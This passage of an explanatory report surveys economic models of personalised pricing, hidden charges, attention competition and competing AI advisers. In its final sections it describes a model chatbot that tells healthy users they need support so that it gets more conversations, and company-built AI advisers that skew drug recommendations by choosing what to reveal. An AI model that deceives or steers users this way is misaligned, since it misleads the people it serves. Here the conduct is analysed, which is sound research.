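Coverage more than doubles, but buyers lose more than two-thirds of their surplus. The new customers value their preferred product at $40 to $90. Sellers can charge many of them that full value because the rival product is worth less to them than it costs to supply. Existing customers with no good second choice also pay more.

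The exponential distribution is a borderline case, because personalised prices would leave buyers' total surplus unchanged if everyone bought at the single price. With other distributions, more potential buyers have to stay out of the market at the single price before personalised prices make buyers worse off overall. Rhodes and Zhou calculated how many would have to stay out of a two-seller market before the results reverse.

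| Distribution of buyers' values | Sellers gain if more than this share stays out | Buyers lose if more than this share stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme value (skewed, with a long upper tail) | 11% | 18% |
| Normal (bell curve) | 15% | 24% |
| Uniform (evenly spread) | 18% | 29% |

Between the two thresholds, the additional sales create enough value for both sellers and buyers to gain. Coverage falls when the product costs more to supply. Sellers with personalised prices pass on the whole cost increase to anyone with a good second choice, because the rival's lowest offer rises by the same amount. Sellers with single prices absorb part of the increase. As the cost approaches the most that anyone would pay, each seller becomes almost a local monopolist. Personalised pricing then at least doubles profits and leaves buyers almost none of the surplus they would get under single prices.

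More sellers usually mean higher coverage, since people are more likely to find something they want. The number of sellers needed before buyers gain from personalised pricing varies a lot. In one set of examples with the same cost, it is three when buyers' values are evenly spread and seven when they follow the extreme value distribution. These figures depend on the distributions chosen, so a regulator can't use them to work out how many rivals a real market needs.

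In the model, a second seller protects buyers if they would also be happy to buy its products and it knows as much about them as the first seller does. CCIA cites this work in support of personalised grocery prices, on the grounds that nearly everyone buys groceries. That doesn't show that buyers have such a second seller, because nearly everyone buys groceries even in a town where one supermarket has a monopoly.

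Tekdir (2026), in *The Welfare Limits of Market Segmentation with Captive Consumers*, models a market with two firms where some buyers are captive, meaning they can buy from only one of the firms, and both firms compete for the rest. Tekdir compares every possible mix of these buyers and every way of sorting them into publicly known groups. For any given level of industry profit, buyers do worst when the firms can perfectly separate captive buyers from contested ones. They do best when the firms can't sort them at all and have equal numbers of captives. In a market like this, data that reveals which buyers are captive harms buyers even though there are two competitors.

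### Unequal data and new entrants

Rival sellers rarely have equally good data. Rhodes and Zhou give the example of Amazon, which knows a lot about its customers' shopping habits, while many smaller retailers that sell similar products on its site do not. In the street example, buyers are better off on average when only A has data than when neither shop does. But the quarter of customers closest to A pay more, up to $120 instead of $80.

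Rhodes and Zhou find that this order can change in their more general model. When costs are low and coverage is high, buyers can be worst off when only some sellers have data. A seller with data uses targeted discounts to win customers who would prefer another product, so some buyers end up with a product that suits them less. Uneven information also helps the industry divide up the market and raises its total profit. Forcing the seller to share its data or stopping it from personalising prices would then help buyers. When costs are high and coverage is low, each additional seller that gets the data makes buyers worse off, so sharing it would hurt them.

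Personalised pricing may also affect how many sellers there are. In a 2022 working paper, Rhodes and Zhou concluded that personalised pricing benefits consumers when firms are free to enter the market. A new seller that knows its customers earns exactly the value it adds to the market, because its margin on each sale equals the product's improvement on the buyer's next best option. So it enters only if that value exceeds its setup costs. If firms keep entering until profits are zero, all the resulting value goes to buyers.

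This argument assumes that entry can continue until profits are exactly zero, which could require a fraction of a firm. According to the 2024 version, buyers can be worse off under personalised prices when the number of firms has to be a whole number. Suppose it costs $30 per customer on the street to open a shop, and A is already there. With single prices, B would earn $40, so it opens and buyers have an average surplus of $100. With personalised prices, B would earn only $20, so it stays away, and A can charge everyone the full value of the product, leaving buyers with no surplus. This outcome is still efficient, because a second shop would save customers only $20 each in travel.

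### Buyers who choose what to reveal

In the models so far, sellers have data about buyers whether or not the buyers agree to share it. In *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2023), buyers decide what to disclose. Sellers can verify whatever a buyer discloses and can draw conclusions from what the buyer keeps private.

Disclosure can help buyers even against a monopolist, but only if they can reveal partial information about how much they value the product. Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly between $0 and $200 and the product costs nothing to supply. The monopolist's best single price is $100, which gives buyers an average surplus of $25. If buyers can reveal only their exact value or nothing, the monopolist charges anyone who reveals their value exactly that amount, so no buyer gains by disclosing.

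Suppose buyers can prove that their value is below some limit. Buyers with values above $100 still pay $100. Those with values between $50 and $100 prove that their value is at most $100, and the monopolist's best price for them is $50. Those with values between $25 and $50 prove that their value is at most $50 and pay $25, and so on. Buyers' average surplus rises to $33, and the seller's profit rises from $50 to $67. Buyers still get less than the $50 they would get under the best grouping in the previous section's surplus triangle, but this outcome doesn't require a well-meaning outsider to sort them into groups.

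Competition makes disclosure much more powerful. As Rhodes and Zhou summarise it, Ali and colleagues find an equilibrium in which buyers with weak preferences reveal them to every seller, while buyers with strong preferences reveal them to everyone except their favourite. On the street with *t* = $80, people in the middle half would tell both shops where they live. People in the quarter closest to A would tell only B, which would then offer them a price of zero. A knows these customers live nearby but not how near, so it charges them all $40, the most that the farthest of them would pay. Nobody pays more than $40, and the average payment is $30, compared with $80 under single prices and $40 when both shops know everything. The result assumes that everyone buys and that buyers can control what each seller learns, so a single privacy setting for all sellers would not be enough.

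*The Source of Data Value* (2026) adds a cost of disclosing to a similar street, so customers disclose only if they gain more than it costs them. The person halfway between the shops has the most to gain, because both shops want their business. If the product is worth so little that no one in the middle would travel to either shop, each shop has its own territory and nobody discloses anything.

### When software does the buying

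In theoretical work from 2026, economists have started to replace human shoppers with software. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, has one seller's pricing software deal with one buyer's purchasing software. Each estimates what the product is worth to the buyer from its own data and follows a rule that its owner fixed in advance. The seller promises to leave the buyer a share *η* of the value, and the buyer's software insists on a share *σ*. They can trade only if

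(1 − *η*) × seller's estimate ≤ (1 − *σ*) × buyer's estimate

Two agents with the same rule can therefore fail to reach a deal. If both shares are 20% and the estimates are $200 for the seller and $170 for the buyer, the seller asks for $160 but the buyer's software accepts no more than $136.

A seller that isn't bound by such a promise has to guess the buyer's limit. If the limit is either $120 or $180 and supply costs nothing, the seller asks for $180 if it thinks the chance of the higher limit is above two-thirds. Otherwise it asks for $120, which the buyer's software will always accept. If a shopping assistant gives away its user's limit, as in Alavi and Nozari's experiment, the seller wouldn't have to guess.

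Xie's core model has no rival sellers, so the buyer's protection comes from refusing offers and from future business. A seller that expects many more sales may avoid overcharging if it would make the buyer's software less likely to deal with it later, unless the seller can return under a new identity. Proof that the seller followed its own rule can also help. In one numerical example without such proof, the seller charges as much as it can and the buyer's software requires 25% of the value. With proof, the seller commits to restraint and the software requires only 5%. But proof that the seller's high estimate is genuine can lead the software to accept a higher price. Xie concludes that sellers may provide too little proof when it mainly benefits buyers and too much when it mainly helps sellers charge more.

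*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models competing sellers, but each seller charges everyone the same price. The market has three products, of high, middle and low quality, and a shopping platform normally shows only two of them. People who compare two products themselves focus too much on whichever attribute stands out, which in this market is price. The AI system can find all three products, has information on how much each shopper values quality, and ignores the platform's commissions.

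Even an AI agent that picks the best available product for every shopper can leave shoppers worse off. Suppose the products have quality levels of 4, 3 and 1, and shoppers value each unit of quality at anywhere from $0 to $100. The platform shows the best two, and shoppers choosing for themselves give quality half the weight they should. Under Guo and colleagues' formulas, the two products cost $31 and $12. If the agent chooses for everyone, those prices rise to $60 and $21, and average consumer surplus falls from $169 to $148. Prices rise because the shoppers' excessive focus on price had kept them low. If shoppers had weighed quality correctly all along, the agent would have slightly lowered both prices and raised their surplus, because it brings a third seller into the market.

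Guo and colleagues also consider an assistant that lists the two best products for each shopper and lets the shopper choose. When the platform normally shows the best and worst products, the assistant lowers the prices of both and raises total consumer surplus. Some shoppers still lose, because seeing the best product next to the middle one instead of the worst persuades them to settle for less quality than they want. When the platform normally shows the best two, the middle seller may stop competing for shoppers who care less about quality and focus on the rest, and both prices go up.

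*Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between AI that could make each check easier for shoppers and AI that could allow more detailed checks before they buy. In a version of the model with similar firms that set their own prices, easier checks never reduce consumer surplus, but more detailed checks can, because they weaken competition. For example, a customer whose agent has ruled out every caterer but one has nobody else to turn to if that caterer charges a high price.

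How much shoppers keep therefore depends on how sellers respond. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated a car rental market where language models played the renters, their assistants and six competing sellers. Half of the renters had an assistant, which could cancel an optional extra that sellers added to the bill by default. When sellers couldn't change their terms, an assistant saved its user $13.70 a day. When sellers could, they raised the daily rate and cut fees, and the saving fell to $8.70. Part of the $8.70 came from assistants making sure their users booked a car at all.

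Huang and Xiao forecast from a simpler model that renters without an assistant would pay $3.60 a day more as a result. In the main simulation, the increase was only $0.40, and the margin of error included zero. The simulated renters read the small print on more than 80% of days, far more often than real people do, but often failed to act on it. The effect also depended on the sellers. Renters without an assistant paid $5.60 a day more in a version where sellers relied heavily on fees and renters didn't read the terms.

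## Theory: when competition itself rewards exploitation

In the previous section, a second seller usually protected buyers because buyers could compare the two offers. But many products have costs or flaws that people overlook, such as bank fees or biased advice, and customers won't leave a company over something they haven't noticed. Competition can even make things worse, because a company can use the money it makes from overlooked costs to advertise a lower price than an honest company can match.

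### Hidden charges

A *hidden charge* is a cost that some buyers overlook when they choose a product. Economists call it a *shrouded attribute*, a term from *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006). One of the paper's examples is the ink-jet printer. Manufacturers advertise a low price for the printer, but its ink costs ten times as much over the printer's life. In a survey the paper cites, only 3% of owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine.

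The economist Carl Shapiro had argued in 1995 that competition would solve this problem, because an honest seller could advertise its lower total cost and win customers. Gabaix and Laibson show why that can fail. Suppose a product costs $20 to supply and comes with an extra that costs the seller nothing. The seller charges $10 for the extra, the most it can get away with. Of the buyers, 60% overlook this charge and end up paying it. The other 40% see it coming and avoid it, with an effort worth $3 to them. The charge brings in an average of $6 per sale, so competing sellers cut the headline price to

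$20 − 0.6 × $10 = $14

Unaware buyers pay $24 in total. Aware buyers bear $17, made up of the $14 price and $3 of effort. The sellers break even.

Now an honest rival offers the product for $20 with the extra included, and runs free advertisements that warn people about the charge elsewhere. The honest rival wins no customers, because anyone who learns about the charge can buy from another seller and avoid it, at a total cost of $17. The other sellers have no reason to warn buyers, because an aware buyer pays them $14 for a product that costs them $20. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

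Hiding the charge works as long as the average income from it exceeds the effort of avoiding it. Here, that requires more than 30% of buyers to overlook the charge.

| Share who overlook the charge | Headline price | Unaware buyers pay | Aware buyers bear | Can an honest seller win aware buyers at $20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $14 | $24 | $17 | No |
| 40% | $16 | $26 | $19 | No |
| 20% | $18 | $28 | $21 | Yes |

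In the last row, hiding the charge no longer works. Sellers disclose it and cut it to $3, low enough that nobody bothers to avoid it, and everyone pays $20 in total.

More competitors help buyers only by lowering the headline price. If weak competition let each seller earn $5 per customer, the headline price in the first row would be $19, and both kinds of buyer would be $5 worse off. Stronger competition removes that $5, but the hidden charge stays at $10, and unaware buyers still end up $7 worse off than aware buyers. The 30% threshold doesn't depend on the number of sellers unless it costs money to educate buyers. In that case, Gabaix and Laibson find that hidden charges are more common where competition is weak.

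Repeat purchases can protect people if they learn quickly. Suppose the charge comes up five times over the life of the product, and avoiding it takes aware buyers $3 worth of effort each time. If unaware buyers learn after paying it three times, the headline price is $2 and aware buyers bear a total of $17 in price and effort, so the honest seller still attracts no buyers. If they learn after paying it twice, the headline price is $8 and the total for aware buyers is $23, so aware buyers prefer the honest seller. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer such fees the longer they have had their accounts. But new customers keep arriving, people forget, and companies invent new charges.

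A company might also profit from a reputation for fair charges, as Ian Ayres and Barry Nalebuff have suggested, but only among people who consider those charges when choosing. Independent reviewers can draw attention to these charges, but Gabaix and Laibson point out that reviewers have interests too. Personal finance magazines, for example, tend to recommend that readers actively manage their investments, which gives readers a reason to keep buying the magazines.

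### Sorting customers by what they overlook

In the models so far, sellers couldn't tell which customers were unaware. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) studies what happens when they can. In its opening example, a bank charges a fixed fee for an account, plus a fee for each dollar a customer overdraws. All customers expect to overdraw by the same amount, but some overdraw by $2 more by mistake, for instance because they mistime a bill payment.

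A higher overdraft fee earns the bank more from these mistakes, but it also discourages everyone from using overdrafts they would find useful. The bank therefore sets a higher fee when more of its customers are likely to make mistakes. The table shows the results in Heidhues and Kőszegi's example when half of the customers make mistakes. A customer's gain is the value of the account minus everything they pay, and the bank's costs are zero.

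| | Competing banks, one offer | Competing banks, sorted customers | Single bank, one offer | Single bank, sorted customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdraft fee per dollar, aware customers | $1 | $0 | $1 | $0 |
| Overdraft fee per dollar, unaware customers | $1 | $2 | $1 | $2 |
| Gain of an aware customer | $5.50 | $5.00 | $0 | $0 |
| Gain of an unaware customer | $3.50 | $3.00 | −$2.00 | −$4.00 |
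| Bank's average profit per customer | $0 | $0 | $5.50 | $6.00 |

When competing banks sort aware customers from unaware ones, both groups lose and no bank gains. Without sorting, the banks use overdraft income to pay each new customer a $2 bonus. With sorting, aware customers lose this bonus, which is worth more than what they save on overdrafts. Unaware customers get a $4 bonus, but they lose more than the extra $2 through higher fees and giving up useful overdrafts.

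Customers are much better off with competing banks than with a single bank, but overdraft fees are the same either way. As in the hidden-charge example, competition lowers only the price customers pay attention to. If people overdrew more because they valued the convenience, competing banks would charge no more than cost whether or not they could sort customers, so sorting would do no harm.

Sorting can also reduce waste. In the hidden-charge example, competing sellers that could identify unaware buyers would offer them a headline price of $10, and those buyers would pay $20 in total instead of $24. Aware buyers would pay $20 instead of bearing $17 in price and effort, and nobody would spend effort avoiding the charge. This works only if aware buyers can't get the $10 offer. Heidhues and Kőszegi find the same pattern in a model of mobile phone plans, though rough sorting can still increase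 waste. In their models, sorting never makes everyone better off.

They note that there is little direct evidence that companies sort customers this way, although doing so would be profitable. An AI system that can estimate from a conversation what someone would pay could probably also tell whether they had thought about fees.

### Overrated products

People who see every price can also pay too much because they overestimate what a product will do for them. A seller that personalises prices charges for these mistakes too, since they raise what someone is willing to pay. Bar-Gill (2019) argues in *Algorithmic Price Discrimination* that this harms consumers more than pricing based on their real preferences, and may also make the market less efficient. For example, someone might pay $60 for a gadget that costs $40 to make and turns out to be worth $30 to them.

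Competition protects people from some of these mistakes. Bar-Gill's *Consumer Misperception in a Hotelling Model* (2019) adds them to the model of a street with a shop at each end. In the previous section, the product was worth $200 and travelling the length of the street cost $80. If everyone thinks the product is worth $240, competing shops still charge the same as before, because each has to beat the other's offer. But if one company owns both shops, it can raise its single price from $160 to $200, which leaves the average customer $20 worse off than if they had bought nothing. If that company can personalise prices, every customer loses $40.

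This protection depends on customers having a second shop worth visiting. If the product is worth only $60 but people think it is worth $70, a shop that personalises its prices can charge a customer who lives next door the full $70.

Competition doesn't protect people who overrate one seller compared with another. Suppose customers think shop B's product suits them $12 better than it really does, and shop A's $12 worse. If both shops personalise prices for the $200 product, this mistake raises B's profit from $20 to $34 per customer on the street and lowers buyers' average surplus from $140 to $135. About 15% of customers buy from B although A would suit them better.

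In this market, a shop gains by exaggerating what sets its product apart, but not by exaggerating what both shops offer. If both shops are equally persuasive, the effects of their exaggerations cancel out. More competitors therefore help against mistakes about the whole product category, but each competitor has a reason to encourage mistakes in its own favour.

### Products that look better than they are

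A platform with data on many users can learn which products make a good impression that doesn't last. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues call such products "glossy" in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2024). In their model, a platform offers a user one product at a time, and the user gradually learns whether it is good. Only bad products disappoint the user, and they all do so eventually, but a glossy one can't until its gloss has worn off. The user pays whatever the product currently seems worth.

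Suppose a good product is worth $100 and a bad one is worth nothing. Half of all products are good, and half of the bad ones are glossy. The user starts by paying $50. If the gloss never wears off, the price of a glossy product rises towards $67, because the user takes the lack of disappointment as a sign that the product is good.

AI lets the platform recognise the glossy products from the experience of similar users, so it knows that every glossy product is bad and that each of the others has a two-thirds chance of being good. If gloss fades quickly, a glossy product will soon disappoint the user, so the platform does better by offering one of the others. The user pays $50 for something worth $67 on average, and both sides gain from the platform's knowledge. If gloss lasts, the glossy product is safer for the platform because the others might disappoint at any time, so the platform offers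 the glossy one and the user pays $50 or more for something worthless.

A larger selection can make this worse. In this example, each product has a one in four chance of being glossy, so the chance that the platform has at least one glossy product to offer is 44% with two products and 94% with ten. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that adding products makes users worse off if gloss lasts long enough, the products look similar at first, and there are already enough of them.

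The model has only one platform, so it can't show whether competition would help. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a summary for the Brookings Institution, says it is unclear whether several competing platforms would manipulate users less, and suggests the answer may depend on whether users recognise that manipulation is possible. The users in the model don't know what the platform has learned about them, so they would have no reason to prefer a rival that promised not to use that knowledge.

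Reviews could help if people wrote them after a product's initial appeal had faded. But someone who reviews a product after one pleasant week helps spread a false impression. This matters for AI systems that give advice, because a user may like an answer straight away and find out only months later that it was wrong.

### Competing for attention

Many free online services earn their money from advertisers, as ChatGPT has started to do. They still compete for users, but partly to sell those users' attention. Suppose an app earns the same amount for every hour of use, and its average user spends 10 hours a month on it. A more compulsive design that raises this to 12 hours increases revenue unless at least a sixth of users leave. A rival makes it easier to leave, but only users who notice and mind the lost time will. If the extra hours would otherwise have gone to the rival, the rival has a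 reason to copy the design.

The legal scholar Maurice Stucke calls this "toxic competition" in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy*. Stucke argues that competition improves privacy when companies' interests match those of their users, but worsens it when companies earn money by profiling and influencing people. He cites the UK competition authority's finding that companies earn about 70% less if they don't use personal data to target advertisements while their rivals do. To make up for that, a company would need an audience more than three times as large.

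Stucke also reports that Meta's AI tools increased the time people spent on Facebook by 8% and on Instagram by 6%. Longer use doesn't prove that users are worse off, since better recommendations could also increase it. The industry was also becoming more concentrated, with Google, Meta and Amazon's share of advertising spending outside China rising from 34% in 2019 to 52% in 2023, by Stucke's figures. This evidence shows that advertising revenue rewards companies for holding people's attention, but not that more rivals would make the problem worse.

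Critics of this kind of argument point out that advertising gives people valuable services for free. DebateUS's *Big Tech Pro*, a collection of debate material, quotes one version of this reply, which describes targeted advertising as ordinary profit-seeking that benefits consumers. The hidden-charge model partly supports the reply, because competing companies in that model use the income from overlooked costs to lower the headline price. But companies rarely pay people to use an app, so the price usually can't fall below zero. Any further advertising income benefits users only if companies compete by improving the service, and they may improve the features that attract people rather than the ones that do them good.

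The risk of losing users can also limit how much a company exploits them. *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (2025) presents a model in which too much advertising drives away the users who care most about quality. These users also contribute the best material, so the platform becomes less attractive to everyone else when they leave. This restraint is probably weaker for an AI assistant, because its answers don't come directly from other users.

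A company that charges for a service without advertisements has much less reason to hold people's attention. But it faces the same problem as the honest seller in the hidden-charge example. People who don't notice the downsides of advertising see only that the other service is free, and those who do notice can often use it with an ad blocker. The paid service can attract people who find advertisements hard to avoid and care enough to pay. More competitors therefore help users most when some of them earn money in a different way.

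### Customers who find it hard to leave

A *switching cost* is the money, time and trouble it takes a customer to move to another supplier. Someone who changes AI assistants, for example, may have to explain their work and preferences again. Gabaix and Laibson mention earlier research, including work by the economist Paul Klemperer, which argues that follow-on prices are high because companies can't commit to them in advance. This can happen even when customers overlook nothing.

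Suppose a service costs $100 a year to supply, customers need it for two years, and switching costs them $30. In the second year, a company can charge its existing customers $130 even if a hundred rivals offer the same service for $100. But competing companies know that each new customer will bring in this extra $30, so they cut the first-year price to $70. Over the two years, customers pay $200, which equals the cost of supplying the service.

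Strong competition for new customers can therefore give people back what they later overpay, but not if the company can't cut the first price far enough. If the switching cost is $30 and the service costs only $10 a year to provide, the first-year price would have to be −$20. A company that instead offers the first year free and charges $40 for the second collects twice the $20 it costs to provide both years. Competition also fails to compensate people if switching becomes harder than anyone expected. If the service costs $100 a year to provide and the switching cost grows from $30 to $80 after people have signed up, the company can charge $180 in the second year, although customers got a first-year discount of only $30.

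Some customers stay with a company because they forget to switch. Heidhues and Kőszegi describe companies that raise prices for customers whose contracts renew automatically. All of these customers expect to look for a better deal, but only some do. Heidhues and Kőszegi cite a study of Hungarian car insurance in which drivers missed out on substantial savings, mainly because they didn't think about switching.

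A company can reassure new customers by promising future prices in a contract. Regulators can make switching easier, for instance by requiring companies to let people take their data with them. If this cut the switching cost from $30 to $5, the second-year price would fall to $105. The first-year price would rise to $95, so people who stayed for both years would still pay $200. But they would be better protected against a company that later raised prices or let its service get worse.

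### Tools that help people notice

AI assistants that read the small print could reduce the number of people who overlook hidden charges. In the first example, this would at first hurt people without an assistant. When the share of buyers who overlook the charge falls from 60% to 40%, those buyers pay $26 instead of $24, because sellers have less income from the charge to put towards a lower headline price. Huang and Xiao's forecast for renters without an assistant follows similar reasoning. Once fewer than 30% of buyers in the example overlook the charge, an honest seller can win aware buyers, and everyone ends up paying $20.

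An assistant that only makes the charge easier to avoid can have the opposite effect. If avoiding it takes $1 of effort instead of $3, a headline price of $14 means a total of only $15 for aware buyers, including the effort. The honest seller then finds it even harder to compete, and hiding the charge works as long as at least 10% of buyers overlook it.

Tools can also help people judge quality. *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* (2026) models guidance about quality and finds that it makes shoppers more selective, so sellers cut prices or leave them unchanged. The average price people pay can still rise, because more of them choose a better and more expensive product, but they gain overall. In Guo and colleagues' model, by contrast, an assistant that corrected shoppers' excessive focus on price could lead sellers to raise prices. The effect on prices therefore depends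 on which mistake the tool corrects.

An assistant also has to judge what sellers and platforms tell it. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) studies markets where platforms compete to have an AI agent choose their recommendations for its user. In one test without a reputation system, a third of the platforms exaggerated. When the agent chose an item that platforms with different styles had both offered, the exaggerating style won 79.7% of the time, an advantage that could only come from presentation. A reputation system lets the agent compare a platform's claims with how purchases turned out, but it works only for flaws that show up after the purchase.

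Adding platforms doesn't solve this problem. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) shows that a new platform is valuable only if it offers something better than what is already available. If a user's best existing option is worth $80, a new platform whose best option is worth $70 adds nothing, and one whose best option is worth $90 adds $10. The user can lose even that $10 if exaggerated claims lead the agent to the wrong choice. In a version of the model where the agent doesn't assess credibility, it is an equilibrium for all platforms to make the strongest claims they can.

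How a platform ranks sellers can matter more than whether they exaggerate. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), sellers could make their product descriptions more persuasive to AI. When the platform ranked products by quality, high-quality sellers invested most in their descriptions, and consumers gained. Consumers still gained when payments for position made up as much as 67% of the ranking, but they lost when payments determined all of it, because sellers of poor products could then buy the top positions.

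## Theory: competing AI providers that advise users

Hidden charges work because customers overlook something, but an adviser can mislead even people who correctly weigh everything they hear, by choosing what to reveal. Economists study this with *Bayesian persuasion*, a model that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. An informed *sender* commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal in each situation. The *receiver* knows the rule, updates their beliefs after hearing the message, and takes the action that then looks best. A sender that always gives the same advice has no influence, because its advice carries no information, but it can mix true and false advice in whatever proportion suits it.

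### A single adviser

*Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) uses this model to study a chatbot that offers emotional support. The chatbot can tell whether a user needs support, but the user is unsure. Users want to talk to the chatbot only if they need support, while its payoff depends only on whether they talk.

Suppose 30 out of 100 users need support, and users talk only if they think there is at least a 50% chance that they need it. Without any advice, nobody talks. An honest chatbot would get 30 conversations. The most profitable chatbot tells all 30 that they need support, and tells 30 of the other 70 the same thing. Its advice is then right half the time, which is just enough for users to follow it, and it gets 60 conversations. In general, if a share *p* of users need support and users want to be at least *x* sure, the chatbot misleads this share of the users who are fine:

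*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *x*)/*x*

Sceptical users therefore get more honest advice. If they wanted to be 75% sure, the chatbot could mislead only 10 of the 70. Users with some sense of their own state are also harder to mislead, so the chatbot has to lie less often to convince all of them.

Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the deception increases use of the chatbot without making users worse off, but the claim about users holds only in comparison with having no chatbot. Suppose each correct choice (talking to the chatbot when they need support, or staying away when they don't) is worth 0.5 to users. Their average payoff is 0.35 without a chatbot, 0.35 with the misleading one and 0.50 with an honest one. The deception therefore lowers their payoff by 0.15 compared with an honest chatbot, which is everything they could have gained from the chatbot's information. The chatbot exploits its users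 if the baseline is an unpaid adviser, who would have told them the truth.

### Advisers with opposite biases

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask whether competition can protect a user when every adviser is biased. They call the deployers "providers". Their game has four steps:

1. Each provider commits to a *conversation rule*, which fixes how its AI system will respond at any point in a conversation. Releasing a model with fixed weights is one way to do this.
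2. The user learns how each system behaves and decides how to question them.
3. The user and the providers each observe something relevant. A doctor has examined the patient, for example, while the AI systems have studied millions of records.
4. They talk, and the user acts. Everyone's payoff depends on what the user does and on the facts of the case.

The result rests on the *market alignment condition*, which requires that some weighted mix of the providers' goals comes close to the user's goals, even if no single provider shares them:

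|*w*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub>(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*<sub>k</sub>*U*<sub>k</sub>(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*, for every action *a* and every state of the world *y*

Here *u* is the user's payoff and *U*<sub>1</sub> to *U*<sub>k</sub> are the payoffs of the *k* providers. The weights *w* are nonnegative and add up to 1. The constant *c* can take any value, because adding a fixed amount to a payoff doesn't change which outcomes anyone prefers. The error *ε* measures how far the best weighted mix of the providers' payoffs is from the user's payoff in the worst case.

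Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems that drug companies have built or sponsored. Each system favours better treatment but also its own company's drug. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of patients need drug A and 40% need drug B. The right drug is worth 10 to the doctor and the wrong one nothing. Each company also values the right treatment at 10, but earns another 15 whenever the doctor prescribes its own drug. If a patient needs drug B, company A would therefore still rather the doctor prescribed drug A, which is worth 15 to the company, than drug B, which is worth 10.

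Neither company shares the doctor's goals, but one of them always earns the 15, so the average of their payoffs is the doctor's payoff plus 7.5, whichever drug the doctor prescribes. The condition therefore holds exactly, with weights of one half, *c* = −7.5 and *ε* = 0.

| What the doctor hears | Patients treated correctly | Doctor's payoff | Company A's payoff | Company B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
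| Nothing | 60% | 6 | 21 | 6 |
| Company B's biased advice | 60% | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| The truth | 100% | 10 | 19 | 16 |

Without advice, the doctor prescribes drug A to everyone. Company B can do better by using the support chatbot's method. Its system recommends drug B to every patient who needs it and to two-thirds of those who don't, which leaves the doctor just willing to follow the advice. Company B's payoff rises from 6 to 18, while the doctor is no better off. But company A's payoff falls to 9. Company A can raise its payoff to 19 by revealing the truth, and company B can't then take that information away from the doctor.

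The companies' payoffs always add up to twice the doctor's payoff plus 15. Whenever the doctor gets less than 10, revealing the truth would therefore raise the companies' combined payoff, so at least one of them would gain by revealing it. This means the doctor can't be badly informed in an *equilibrium*, a state in which no provider can gain by changing its own rule. The general proof uses the same reasoning with weighted payoffs. Replacing the user's payoff with the weighted mix introduces an error of up to *ε*, and switching back introduces another, so the user may fall short by up to 2*ε*.

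### Three versions of the guarantee

Collina and colleagues prove three main theorems, each with a different assumption about how the user behaves. In each, they compare the user's payoff with the payoff from a single provider that fully shared the user's goals.

| How the user behaves | What must hold besides market alignment | Largest possible shortfall in any equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Consults every provider and makes the best use of what they reveal | A fully aligned provider could lead the user to the best action | 2*ε* |
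| Consults every provider, always reports current beliefs honestly, and sometimes picks a slightly worse action | The user's information and the providers' information largely overlap | 2*ε*, plus an allowance for estimation errors and one for imperfect choices |
| Tests every provider, then uses only the best one | Nothing | 2*ε* |

The theorem about the user who tests every provider and picks one is the easiest to apply. For instance, a hospital might try several systems for a month and sign a contract with the provider of the best one. If that system withholds useful information, any rival provider can win the contract by revealing it, and under the market alignment condition at least one rival has an incentive to do so.

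The theorem about the user who reports beliefs honestly requires less strategic skill, but its guarantee is very weak at realistic lengths of conversation. A user who chooses more accurately (a higher *λ* in the formula) loses less from imperfect choices, at most log(number of actions)/*λ*. But a higher *λ* also makes estimation errors matter more, because the user reacts more sharply to small differences, and only longer conversations reduce those errors. With two actions, payoffs from 0 to 1 and perfect market alignment, the formula requires more than 10²⁸ rounds of conversation to keep the shortfall below 0.1. Real conversations may do far better than this worst-case bound, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

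Consulting several biased advisers may not help a user if the advisers ignore one another. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and a defendant who is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor wants a conviction and the defence lawyer wants an acquittal, but each prefers the verdict they want to be correct. Their payoffs add up to the judge's, so the market alignment condition holds. A prosecutor who ignores the defence lawyer does best by revealing nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer, also planning alone, presents half of guilty defendants as innocent. The judge hears both and gets 5/3 on average, the same as from convicting everyone without listening. If the prosecutor knew what the defence was doing, they could double their own payoff from 2/3 to 4/3 by revealing the truth, and the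 judge would get 2.

### When every adviser has the same bias

The doctor is protected because one company's gain from a biased recommendation is the other's loss. Suppose instead that 40% of patients need a drug, the rest would recover without one, and every provider earns 15 whenever the doctor prescribes any drug. As before, the doctor and the providers all value correct treatment at 10.

Every provider now has the same goals, so any weighted average of those goals has the same bias. With weights that add up to 1, the error *ε* is at least 7.5. The theorem then guarantees the doctor no more than 10 − 2 × 7.5 = −5, which is too low to be useful.

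The doctor can do badly in equilibrium. If every system recommends a drug to all the patients who need one and to two-thirds of those who don't, each provider's payoff is 18 and the doctor's is 6, the same as without advice. A provider that offered honest advice would win the doctor's business, but its payoff would fall to 16. Adding a hundred providers with the same commission wouldn't change this. Honest advice from everyone is also an equilibrium, since no provider can hide what its rivals reveal, but nothing makes the market move towards it.

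Adding a single provider that earns no commission would solve the problem. Its goals match the doctor's, so the market alignment condition holds with all the weight on that provider, however many biased rivals it has. For advice, variety in how providers earn money can matter more than the number of providers.

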